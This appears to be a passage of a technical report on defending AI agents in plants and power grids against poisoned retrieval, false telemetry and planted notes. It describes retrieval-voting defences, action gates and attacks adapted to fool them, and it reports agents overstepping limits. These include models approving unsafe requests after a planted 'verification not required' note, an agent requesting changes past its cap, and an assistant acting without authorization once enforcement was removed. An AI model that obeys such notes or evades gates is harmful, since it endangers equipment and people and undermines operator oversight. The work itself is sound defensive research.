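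Free-text answers are harder to count, because "the valve was shut" and "closed" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It then asks the model to answer from the most frequent keywords, without the passages.

With one planted passage out of ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers. These worst-case figures hold even against an attacker who knows the whole system. Under the two kinds of attack they tested, the models still answered 51% to 72% of the short-answer questions correctly, and the attacker's chosen answer appeared in at most 15% of cases. When half the passages were planted, the guarantee disappeared.

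When there was no attack, the method lowered accuracy on short-answer questions by at most 7 percentage points. It was less suited to long answers. The keyword version lowered scores for biographies by up to 14 points out of 100, because keywords discard much of the detail. Answers also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to produce.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) loses less information because it uses the vote only to choose the documents. The model again answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the first model writes the final answer from the full text of those documents. If two groups tie for largest, the software chooses the one with higher-ranked documents.

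The table compares the methods on GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. In the attacks, the highest-ranked document contained a planted instruction. Short answers are scored by percentage correct, and biographies on a 100-point scale.

| Method | Short answers, no attack | Short answers, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 49 | 81 | 66 |
| Keyword vote of Xiang and colleagues | 71 | 68 | 61 | 60 |
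| Largest consistent group of Shen and colleagues | 76 | 70 | 80 | 78 |

The consistent group clearly performs better here, but its guarantee is more fragile. With a perfect contradiction test, the method would select exactly the genuine documents whenever they were a majority. With an imperfect test, the proof covers cases where no more than a fifth of the documents are false, and the chance of selecting a false one shrinks as the number of documents grows. The proof also requires the test to make few errors. With two false documents out of ten, for example, the test must wrongly find a contradiction between two genuine answers less than about 6% of the time. The model that Shen and colleagues used for this test scores about 91% on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores don't measure exactly this error rate, but they suggest that the guarantee may not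 hold in practice.

A newer method, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), compares groups of passages instead of single ones. It converts each possible group into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. The guarantee holds only if most groups contain no planted passage. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. With two planted passages, 28 pairs are clean, a majority, but with three, only 21 are. In one test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and the model answered 71% of questions correctly.

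Tan and colleagues guarantee a limit on how far the planted text can shift the combined meaning, but a small shift in meaning can still be a dangerous error. Software that compares sentences by subject and wording would treat "The level is 2.48 metres" and "the level is 3.30 metres" as nearly the same. A method that compares meanings would therefore probably work poorly on plant measurements.

All three methods also depend on having several passages that can answer the question, and a plant often doesn't have them. If a single technician's note warns that a sensor reads high, ten routine entries based on the sensor's readings would outvote it. Answering from each passage separately also rules out any check that needs two records at once, such as comparing a flow log with a level log. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that combine several passages to future work. A plant agent should probably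 use votes only for questions that many people have answered independently, and use mass balances and similar checks for measurements.

### When sources fail together

Every count so far has treated the sources as independent. Suppose each of three channels is wrong 1% of the time, and p stands for that 1%. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two are wrong at once is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.03%

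Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that makes all three wrong at once, such as a power fault or a mistake in a common calibration procedure. That cause alone makes the vote wrong 0.1% of the time. Separate failures add about 0.02%, for a total of about 0.12%.

| Channels | Majority wrong, no shared failures | Majority wrong, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
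| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Three channels are still much better than one, but adding two more achieves almost nothing if they share the same weakness. Keeping three channels and reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a fiftieth would be more effective, cutting the error rate to about 0.05%. At Texas City, the same leaking valves delayed repairs to both the level transmitter and the separate alarm, so the second instrument gave little extra protection.

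The table describes accidents. An attacker doesn't need to wait for a shared failure if one password gives access to all three channels.

People who work separately still tend to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested a method in which several teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*).

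One plausible explanation is that some cases are difficult for everyone. Every team can also copy the same mistake from a shared specification. For example, if three safety programs look up a tank's height in the same equipment register, a wrong entry will give all three the wrong height, however different their code is.

The experiment was controversial among supporters of the method, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misdescribing it. Extra versions may still be useful, but the result means that multiplying their failure rates together doesn't give a reliable answer.

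Testing may not be able to justify that multiplication either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for extremely reliable systems. If each of three channels fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, a majority will fail together about once in 33 million cases. Confirming that rate would take well over 100 million trials, and a shorter test could easily miss a modest number of shared failures.

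Language models have revived interest in N-version programming because extra versions of a program now cost very little (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). Versions written by the same model may well share more mistakes than those written by different people. Using models from different developers should help somewhat, since the models in NRT-Bench mostly failed on different attacks.

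### Ten copies of one record

Suppose the historian has a false level of 2.48 metres for 10:00. Ten documents then repeat the figure, including the operator's shift log, a daily report, a spreadsheet and a maintenance request. An agent retrieves all ten, along with a note from a technician who measured 3.30 metres with a tape. If the agent counts each document as one vote, the false level wins ten to one, although there are only two independent sources, the historian and the technician.

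The guarantees for retrieval fail here because they assume a limit on the number of false passages. One false entry in the historian has produced ten such passages without anyone planting text.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that no method can reliably tell independent reports from copies by reading the documents alone. Suppose two reports both say that a valve is closed, each report is right 70% of the time, and the valve was equally likely to be open or closed beforehand. If the reports are independent, the probability that the valve is closed is about 84%. If one is a copy of the other, it is still 70%. The reports look identical in both cases, so any rule that considers only their content must be wrong in at least one.

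Bara also measured the harm from this miscounting. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue, and software combined the estimates into a range meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained the true figure 94% of the time. When the software treated 32 reports on the same memo as independent, the range was much too narrow and contained the true figure only 26% of the time. Treating 16 reports as independent caused no such problem when each came from a separate memo.

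A standard formula gives the number of independent reports that m related ones are worth:

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. For exact copies ρ is 1, so ten copies count as one report. Separate readings of the same memo can count for slightly more, because a second reading may correct a mistake in the first. But Bara found that the model tended to repeat its own mistakes. His estimates imply a ρ of about 0.8, at which ten reports count as roughly 1.2 independent reports. Finding a second record is therefore more useful than asking the same model to read one record ten times.

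Removing documents that resemble each other does not solve the problem. Bara tested a filter that grouped reports by similarity. Changing the style of the reports shifted the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by 0.04. In a plant, such a filter might merge two technicians' independent readings because both wrote "level 3.30 m", yet keep both a chart and a paragraph from the same sensor.

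A better approach is to group documents by origin before voting and give each origin one vote. Xia looks for extra evidence whose provenance doesn't overlap with anything that might be corrupt, and uses voltage readings from customers' meters. The provenance has to include both the instruments and supporting records such as scales, calibration sheets and clock settings.

Bara notes that a provenance record can be false and cannot rule out an unrecorded common cause. For example, the same foam may cause two gauges from different manufacturers to give wrong readings.

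The number of independent sources also depends on what might have gone wrong. Suppose the tank has a level gauge and two flow meters, and all three report through one controller to one historian. If the gauge's float sticks, the flow meters provide independent evidence, and a mass balance should reveal the fault. If someone gains control of the historian, they can change all three records together, so the records count as one source. The technician's tape measurement is independent in both cases, unless the technician enters it into the historian and the agent reads it from there.

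## Do independent checks stop an agent from acting on false data?

An action gate is a program outside the agent that must approve each action before the command reaches the equipment. A gate can stop an agent that has miscalculated or followed a planted instruction. Whether it can stop an agent that reasons correctly from false data depends on where the gate gets its own data. Two simulation studies from 2026 tested this for power grids.

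### A gate that simulates each action

Rafy's TwinGridShield accepts four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a power line, disconnect some demand, or do nothing. For each proposed command, it takes a snapshot of the grid's estimated state and calculates the command's effects using a network twin, a computer model of the grid. It releases the command only if the grid would stay connected and every line, generator and disconnection would stay within its limit. Otherwise it withholds the command and gives a human operator a list of the limits the command would have broken.

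In 500 trials on a 14-bus test grid, a simulated source of bad commands made 421 unsafe proposals. The gate released none of them and let every safe command through. A typical check took about 0.2 milliseconds.

The perfect score is weak evidence of safety on a real grid, because Rafy used the same model and data to run the gate and to decide which commands were unsafe. The score shows that the program applies its own rules correctly. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a further experiment as the main test. In that experiment, the gate kept its model, but the simulated grid no longer matched it.

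| Size of the mismatch | Unsafe actions accepted, wrong demand readings | Unsafe actions accepted, true line ratings below the modelled ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

A line's rating is the most power it can safely carry. Suppose the model lists a rating of 100 MW but the line can safely carry only 80 MW. If a command would raise the flow to 90 MW, the gate approves it and the line overloads. Errors in the demand readings did less harm than the rating errors, which were all too high, because some demand readings were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out.

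NERC's *ERO Enterprise Themes and Best Practices for Sustaining Accurate Facility Ratings* (2022) reports that inaccurate ratings can go undetected for long periods. This can happen when a crew replaces equipment after a hurricane, or one utility buys another, and nobody compares the records with what is installed. The weakest component sets the rating for the whole line, so one unrecorded replacement can make it wrong. Bradford's *FAC-008 Inventory Change Management* reports that ratings were still on the list of risks for compliance monitoring in 2026.

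The size of Rafy's errors is also realistic. Certrec's *Mississippi Power Company (MPC) Noncompliant With FAC-009-1 R1* reports that one utility had to lower 15 of its ratings by 7% to 44%. But Rafy lowered every rating on the grid at once, and the ratings were invented for the experiment. If only a few ratings were wrong, the share of unsafe actions accepted would probably be well below 30%.

NERC recommends that inspectors walk through the substations, photograph the nameplates and compare them with the database, and that they be independent of whoever maintains the ratings. Their inspections give the gate's model evidence from outside the database, but the process is slow. A utility that inspected a fifth of its sites each year would need five years to cover them all.

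### When the agent and the gate share evidence

If false data lead an agent to propose an unsafe action, a gate that checks the action against the same data will probably approve it. Xia studied this problem and calls it a shared-evidence failure. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) likewise argues that, in audits of AI agents generally, a checker that reads the same records through the same connection as the agent inherits that connection's faults, even if the checker contains no AI. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of safety checks for autonomous machines, concludes that a monitor must also judge whether the estimated state is reliable enough to support the action.

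Many independent checks don't test the data. For example, the rules that Mylonas and colleagues enforced in their control-room assistant would operate the same way even if every measurement were false.

Xia's experiments simulated a feeder (a local distribution grid) with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage nearby, so the operator limits how much each installation may export. In each test, someone asks the operator to raise the limit for two to five installations that are producing less than they could. The request is safe if every voltage stays within 5% of its nominal value afterwards, which means no higher than 126 volts on a 120-volt supply.

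One simulation represented the real grid, and only the scoring program had full access to it. A second ran alongside it as the operator's network twin, with its own records, a limited set of measurements and a state estimator. Xia tested 1,654 requests, all deliberately set near the voltage limit. Safe requests would leave the highest voltage between 124.8 and about 125.9 volts, while unsafe ones would raise it to between 126.1 and 127.8 volts.

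The ordinary gate adds the voltage rise predicted by the twin to the estimated voltage. It approves the request if the total is within the limit and bad-data detection has raised no alarm. On accurate data, it approved only 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Xia then falsified the telemetry from the solar installations in a way that left almost no residual for the bad-data tests to detect, and the gate approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests in that set.

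The table compares this gate with the alternatives. Xia measured the approvals under false data and the rejections on accurate data.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the agent's evidence | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Reads four solar voltages again and compares them with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
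| Reads four solar voltages again and recalculates the result from them | 82% | 18% |
| Reads four customer meters and compares them with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Reads four customer meters and recalculates the result from them | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, plus a small trial of the action | 3.1% | 22% |

Tightening the limit by a margin was a poor defence. An attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside the tighter limit, and a margin wide enough to stop most attacks also rejected every safe request, because all the safe requests were within 1% of the original limit.

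Reading the solar voltages again hardly helped. A second reading can expose a random glitch, but whoever falsified the original values can send the same false values again through the corrupted channel.

The customer meters send their readings through a separate system, which Xia assumed the attacker could not alter. The result depends on this assumption, because meters that shared a compromised server with the solar telemetry would not be an independent check on it.

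### Checking the claim instead of the estimate

With the same four customer meters, the gate could let through 58% of unsafe requests or 3.2%, depending on how it used their readings. To see why, suppose a house's true voltage is 124.8 volts and the request would raise it by 1.8 volts, to 126.6. False telemetry has lowered the estimated voltage to 124.0 volts. The customer's meter has a typical error of nearly 0.4 volts but happens to read the correct 124.8.

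| What the gate does with the meter reading | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 124.0 + 1.8 = 125.8 | Approve |
| Compares it with the estimate | 124.8 − 124.0 = 0.8, about two typical errors | Approve |
| Blends it into the estimate | 124.1 + 1.8 = 125.9 | Approve |
| Recalculates the result from it | 124.8 + 1.8 = 126.6 | Reject |

A gap of two typical errors between the estimate and the meter reading is too common to justify an alarm, so comparing them misses a false estimate that is off by that much, even when the error is large enough to matter. The gate doesn't need to determine whether the estimate is false, because it recalculates the result from the meter reading and checks only whether the action would be safe if the meter is right.

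Blending worked poorly here, though it is the natural choice for an engineer because a state estimator is designed to combine all the available readings. The false solar readings limited the correction because the estimator treats them as about as accurate as the customer meters, and few other measurements contradict them. In the median case, four customer readings removed only 16% of the false shift in the estimate, which is the figure used in the example.

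Xia compared the two approaches after adjusting both to reject about the same share of safe requests. The recalculating gate let through 8.4% of unsafe requests, and the blending estimator let through 31.9%. With 16 meters blended in, the estimator still let through 15% of unsafe requests, roughly the same share as the recalculating gate with one meter.

Blending worked much better when Xia told the estimator to give the solar telemetry very little weight. It approved 10.4% of unsafe requests, too close to 8.4% to establish a real difference. But this method requires the operator to decide in advance which channel to distrust, choose the weight and recalibrate the bad-data tests. Recalculating takes only one addition and one comparison per meter, which an auditor can check by hand.

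The estimator did better than the recalculating gate in some conditions. When only the telemetry from the requesting installations was false, the estimator with reduced weights approved 8.1 percentage points fewer unsafe requests, because enough accurate readings remained to produce a correct estimate.

### How many readings, and how accurate?

Near a limit, ordinary meter error matters too, so extra readings made Xia's gate both safer and more obstructive:

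| Customer-meter readings | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests rejected on accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 37% |

Each additional meter makes the check more likely to catch a voltage that would be too high, but also more likely to block a safe request because an untampered meter reads slightly high. Xia suggests combining more readings with a small tolerance above the limit.

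More accurate meters reduce both kinds of mistake. When Xia lowered each meter's constant error from 0.5% to 0.1%, the share of unsafe requests that passed the four-meter recalculation fell from 4.0% to 1.4%, and the share of safe requests rejected fell from 36% to 9%.

How well a check works also depends on which meters it reads. Xia's gate reads the meters where the twin predicts the largest rise in voltage. When it instead read those with the highest estimated voltage after the action, unsafe approvals increased from 3.2% to 15%, because false telemetry can lower that estimate and keep the gate from reading the most revealing meter.

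The four-meter recalculation rejected about a fifth of safe requests, but most of these would have ended close to the voltage limit. On accurate data, it rejected 56% of the safe requests that would end within about 0.3 volts of the limit and 1% of those that would end between 0.9 and 1.2 volts below it. An operator could therefore use this check only for requests with a small predicted margin, which would save time because an on-demand reading from a customer's meter takes minutes. But the predicted margin comes from the estimate that may be false, so the operator would have to set a generous threshold and also check some requests with larger predicted margins.

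### Attackers who know the gate

The false data described so far targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then assumed an attacker who knows how each gate works, which meters it will read and how strict it is, but can still alter only the solar telemetry. To avoid tuning the test to familiar cases, Xia fixed the attack method before generating 300 new requests. Of these, 143 were unsafe.

At first, the gate that used customer meters and a small trial approved 87% of unsafe requests, and both versions of the estimator approved 98%. The gate was less independent than it seemed because, although it took the present voltage from customer meters, the twin still used the solar installations' own telemetry to predict how much the voltage would rise.

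Xia changed the twin so that it starts from the export limits the operator has set, which the attacker can't alter. On accurate data this changed the predicted rise by at most 0.004%, so the repair costs almost nothing. It helped every design, but unequally:

| Gate, facing attacks adapted to it | Unsafe requests approved before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculates from customer meters, plus a small trial | 87% | 20% |
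| Blends customer meters into the estimate | 98% | 78% |
| The same, with little weight on solar telemetry | 98% | 36% |

The 20% is still much worse than the original 3.1%. Attacks aimed at the ordinary gate got 11% of unsafe requests through on the new cases, so part of the difference probably comes from those cases and from gate settings that reject fewer safe requests. The rest comes from smaller distortions of the predicted rise that the repair did not remove. Xia predicted that at least 90% of the adapted attacks would shift the rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% stayed within that range.

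Most of the unsafe requests that were approved would have exceeded the limit only slightly. Among the 39 requests that would have exceeded it by more than 0.5%, the repaired gate approved 1.7% and the ordinary blend approved 43%. This fits how recalculation works, because if a meter's reading has not been falsified and the predicted rise is nearly right, an approved request can exceed the limit at that meter only by about the combined error in the reading and the prediction.

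Xia's attacker searched a fixed set of 18 candidate attacks for each case, so an attacker with more time might exceed 20%. The repair is probably the more lasting result, because it applies to any gate that uses a model. Engineers need to trace the source of every number in the safety calculation, including the numbers the model uses for its prediction.

### Wrong labels in the network records

Errors in the network records were harder to catch than false telemetry. They corrupt the twin's network model, which false telemetry leaves intact. Most feeders carry power on three phases, and a small solar installation usually connects to one of them. If the records list it on the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place. The customer meters can't fully correct this because their phase labels come from the same records.

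The small trial is meant for such cases. The gate first allows a quarter or half of the requested change and measures whether the voltages move as predicted. A constant error in a meter cancels out, because it affects the readings before and after equally. The trial added almost nothing against false telemetry, but it helped against wrong records:

| Error in the records | Unsafe requests approved, shared evidence | Unsafe requests approved, customer meters and trial |
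|---|---|---|
| Solar installation on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line impedance 60% above the recorded value | 24% | 10% |
| Regulator setting reported one step low | 14% | 1% |
| Inverter's voltage control off, recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| Capacitor bank on, recorded as off | 0% | 0% |
| Switches in a different position | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for capacitors and switches come from bad-data detection, which catches errors this large. It also stops safe work. When the recorded position of a switch was wrong, the ordinary gate rejected every safe request and would have kept doing so until somebody corrected the record.

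With phase errors, recalculation alone approved 28% of unsafe requests, the trial alone approved 21%, and the two together approved 12%. Most of the remaining failures followed a trial of only a quarter of the requested change, which moved the voltage too little to distinguish from meter noise. A larger trial would reveal more, but any trial changes a live grid and can push the voltage over the limit, as happened in 0.1% of the simulated runs with phase errors.

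Blakely and Reno, in *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries*, checked the phase labels of customers on three feeders in the north-eastern United States. The voltages of customers on the same phase rise and fall together, so software can group customers by their meter readings without using the labels. On one feeder with 1,055 customers, about 9% appeared to have the wrong label. In one place, the records listed 15 customers, served by four transformers, as phase B, but they all seemed to be on phase A. The published counts for the other two feeders imply that about 18% of labels were wrong.

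Nobody had checked every connection in the field, so some of these apparent errors may be mistakes by the software. Blakely and Reno confirmed some of the errors with street-level photographs that show which wire a transformer is attached to. The utility had put extra work into the first feeder's records, which may explain why that feeder did better.

In *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2025) worked with Oncor, a Texas utility whose records were in a similar condition. Its records of transformer connections and phases were about 80% accurate. Emergency repairs after storms had left some out of date, and people had typed others in wrongly. Field inspectors had found customers listed under transformers that were miles away or across a river. By combining addresses, voltage readings and each transformer's capacity, Li and colleagues raised the accuracy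 above 95% on three feeders.

The other errors Xia simulated are also familiar types. In *Identifying Common Errors in Distribution System Models*, Blakely, Reno and Peppanen list wrong switch and capacitor states, wrong inverter settings, unrecorded solar panels, mistaken time zones and confusion between units of power. On one real feeder, about 40 customers had meter data but no matching location in the network records.

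In Xia's tests, only one solar installation at a time was on the wrong phase. Results could be considerably worse on a feeder where a tenth or more of the phase labels are wrong. A utility should therefore probably use its customer meters to correct the labels before it relies on the same meters to check an agent's actions. Blakely and Reno's software assigns each group of customers the phase that most of its existing labels show, so it can correct wrong labels only when they are a minority of the group.

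### What Claude models checked without being told

All of these results apply to requests from any source, whether an AI agent, a person or an ordinary program. Xia also had three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on the requests. The models could run the state estimator, get a prediction from the twin, read up to 12 customer meters and try out up to half of the requested change. Each tool labelled the provenance of its output. The models could then approve the request in full or in part, reject it or pass it to a human.

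The models did much better than the ordinary gate. Xia had expected them to fail as it did, because their tools gave them the same false estimate. With no gate and no instruction to verify anything, they read customer meters in 89% to 100% of runs. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced the request, rejected it or passed it on. The table shows how many unsafe requests ended with a voltage above the limit. The simple program in the first row relies on the estimate and the twin.

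| Decision-maker, with no gate | False telemetry | False telemetry and a planted note | Wrong phase label | Share of safe solar release carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 | 68% |

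A subtler version of the false telemetry, which changed the estimate as little as possible, also caused no violations.

The planted note seemed to come from the company that manages the solar installations, and it said that verification was not required. After reading it, Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without checking any meters. Sonnet read 12 meters before its one unsafe approval, but all 12 were at the solar installations that the request came from, and the twin had predicted the largest rise elsewhere. An agent can therefore make many checks and still miss the relevant one. The attacker used only a single sentence to cause these failures, though they occurred in just three of 87 runs.

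These models searched for evidence far more often than the ones Joo and Kim tested, which seldom searched the plant's documents. Xia's models are larger and newer than most open-weight models, and a tool that lists nearby meters strongly encourages a model to read them. The result may not apply to an agent whose independent evidence is in a separate system it hasn't been told about.

The models' caution led them to release less power. On accurate data, they carried out 68% to 76% of the safe release that the solar installations had requested, while the simple program combined with Xia's gate carried out 96%. Under false telemetry, that combination let through only one of the 29 unsafe requests. For this narrow task, it was more useful than a cautious agent on its own.

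Writing the checking procedure into the prompt made little difference. With the procedure in the prompt, no model approved an unsafe request in full under false telemetry, with or without the note. But with wrong phase labels, the three models together caused seven violations, compared with five when they used their own judgment, a difference that could easily be chance. A program that followed the written procedure exactly caused six violations in 23 unsafe requests, which suggests that the procedure was too coarse. Rules simple enough to fit in a prompt leave out the statistical tests that the gate uses.

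### Does the check have to be compulsory?

When Xia applied the gate to the decisions the models had made without one, it removed seven of their eight violations and added none. A wrong phase label caused the remaining violation.

That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the check's quality from the effect of making it unavoidable. Xia therefore ran a further experiment that gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one version, using it was optional. In the other, the grid carried out an approval only if the gate had issued a token for exactly those export limits. Xia ran each model 298 times in each version.

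| Decision-maker | Runs that used the gate when voluntary | Violations, voluntary | Violations, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Program that never uses the gate | 0% | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Requiring the two models to use the gate made no measurable difference to safety. They used it nearly every time, even with the planted note present. Almost all of the violations came from requests that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase labels, and requiring an agent to use a check does not correct such errors.

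Making the gate compulsory prevented every violation by the program that never used it, but also blocked every safe release, because the program never obtained a token. An operator can't know in advance whether the next model, or the next planted note, will produce an agent that behaves like Haiku or like that program. The requirement reduced safe release by between 2 and 5 percentage points for the two models, which seems a small loss in exchange for removing that uncertainty. Mylonas and colleagues' assistant acted without authorization once they removed the enforcing software, which is another reason not to rely on agents to comply voluntarily.

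The agent trials are small, covering three models from one developer, with about 50 cases for each condition and tools that Xia designed. The attackers adapted to the gates but not to the models' own way of checking. Because adapted attacks weakened the gates so much, a determined attacker using false telemetry would probably cause some violations, although the trials recorded none.

### From live estimates to stored history

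Xia falsified a current estimate of the grid, and none of the agents retrieved old records. That difference may not matter for some decisions. If an archive falsely showed that large releases of solar power never raised the voltage above 125 volts, an agent might request another large release. The gate would still read the meters, add the predicted rise and reject the request if the total was too high. A fresh tape measurement could protect a water tank in the same way, whatever level the data historian has stored.

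A gate that recalculates from fresh measurements works only for harm that those measurements can predict. If a false work order records an alarm as repaired, an agent may postpone the real repair. No voltage or level is out of range when the agent makes that decision, so the gate has nothing to recalculate. A small trial also can't reveal how a feeder behaved last summer. Stored readings from customer meters could help to check old voltages, but only if the meters' clocks and phase labels are reliable.

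The gates also rely on stored records, including line ratings, phase labels and equipment settings. Xia's tests with wrong records are therefore the closest either study came to testing false operational history. The independent gate performed worse on wrong records than on any other type of error that wasn't adapted to defeat it.

Both studies tested each action separately, using conditions at a single moment. Rafy used a simplified model that leaves out voltage. Xia used one feeder, and every near-limit request came from the area behind a single voltage regulator. The simulated customer meters in Xia returned readings without delay. On a real feeder, clouds can change the solar output in the minutes it takes to collect the readings. An agent might also raise the export limits in ten small steps over an afternoon, and each step would need its own check. Neither study measured how often such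 a sequence would end above the limit.

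## What should an agent do when the records and the physics disagree?

An operator asks an agent to add a metre of water to a tank four metres deep. The historian gives the level as 2.48 metres and shows no change over the past hour, so there seems to be room. But the flow meters show 60 m³ entering and 44 m³ leaving in that hour. The tank has a floor area of 20 m², so the extra 16 m³ should have raised the level by 0.8 metres, to about 3.3. At that level, adding another metre would make the tank overflow.

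Ordinary meter error can't explain a gap that large. Either a record is false or water is leaking, and the agent or the operator has to decide what to do before anyone knows which.

### Tracing the record

Tracing the figure of 2.48 metres to its source is a useful first step, but ordinary agent logs are a poor guide to this. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs on which the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. They recommend source and trust labels, which also have to be kept in every later summary. If one summary mixes a technician's reading with an unverified email, the software may have to treat the whole summary as untrusted, so they suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately.

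Summaries can also leave out constraints that users have set. In another test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, programs that condense an agent's working history kept an average of only 17% of them. An instruction never to fill the tank above 3.5 metres could disappear this way before the agent decides.

The agent should check units and timestamps next, because a wrong tank height or clock can make accurate meters disagree. Here, the level sensor may have lost its connection an hour ago, and the historian may have repeated the last value since then. In that case the level record is out of date, and the flow meters are probably right.

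If the units and times are correct, an independent reading can show whether the level reading is false or the tank is leaking. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank would show about 32 kilopascals at a depth of 3.3 metres and 24 at 2.48. Even a cheap gauge could detect that difference. The gauge should not report through the same controller as the level sensor.

The agent should also consider how much harm the action would do if the record were false. If the true level is 3.3 metres, adding 20 m³ would spill about 6 m³, which would be a nuisance with clean water but a disaster with petrol. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and four other agencies, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

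A rough calculation can show when a further check is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the record is false, L the loss from acting on it, and C the cost of a check that would reliably catch the error. The check is worth making if

pL > C

If a spill would cost $10,000 and a tape measurement costs $50, the operator should send a technician whenever the chance of a false record exceeds 0.5%. A failed balance raises the chance far above that. The calculation is less useful when lives are at risk, or when someone may have tampered with the record, since a plant has little basis for estimating how likely deliberate falsification is.

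### Choosing a response

The agent could use the record as it is, which is reasonable if the checks pass or the action is small and easy to reverse. It could also use the record with a wider error, treating the level as anything from 2.48 to 3.3 metres. Another half metre would fit at either end of that range, but a full metre would not. This approach fails if the true level is outside the range. At Texas City, the display showed 2.4 metres, and a range around that reading would have been useless unless it extended to 48 metres.

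When the records and the physics disagree, the agent should usually take another reading if there is time. Otherwise it can hand the decision to a person or move the equipment to a known safe state. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) lists similar options for robots. When a verifier disagrees with a model's commands, the system can stop carrying them out, request new ones early or switch to a fallback controller.

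An agent may not stop when it should. In one of Joo and Kim's live runs, the agent kept requesting changes after reaching its cumulative limit, and the run ended after five consecutive refusals. Every run finished with the plant's original settings restored and read back, a simple example of returning to a known state.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) measured how often an agent needed a person. A small Qwen model worked through normal, ambiguous and drifting cases under two configurations of the surrounding controls, with 72 runs in each:

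| Result | Stricter controls | Looser controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe attempts | 64 | 28 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 16 |
| Runs completed | 54 | 52 |
| Runs handed to a person | 18 | 4 |

The stricter controls prevented every unsafe action without reducing the number of completed runs, but a quarter of the runs ended with a person taking over. The model attempted more unsafe actions under these controls, which may just be because it tried again after each refusal. The researchers did not evaluate what people did after taking over, so the results can't show whether the handovers led to good decisions.

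The agent also has to hand over early enough for the operator to investigate, for example by reporting the conflict before it starts filling the tank. If it waits until it has closed the outlet and is pumping in 60 m³ an hour, the last 14 m³ of space will be gone in 14 minutes.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Even refusing the request doesn't make the tank safe, because water is still flowing in and out. The table shows what three simple choices would do, assuming a leak of 16 m³ an hour if the true level is 2.48 metres and no leak if it is 3.3 metres.

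| Choice | If the level is really 2.48 m | If the level is really 3.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the flows alone | Stays level | Overflows in about 50 minutes |
| Stop the inlet pump | Empties in about 50 minutes | Empties in about 90 minutes |
| Reduce the inflow to 44 m³ an hour | Empties in about 3 hours | Stays level |

Stopping the pump could soon cut off whatever the tank supplies, even though it seems cautious. Reducing the inflow gives a technician about three hours to measure the level, whichever record is right. An engineer could work this out for each tank in advance, which is safer than having an agent improvise during a fault.

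A large plant is harder to stop than a tank. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* describes both as significantly more hazardous than normal operation. It cites an industry figure, based on data from the early 1990s, that incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. A 2010 study attributed half of refinery incidents to startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

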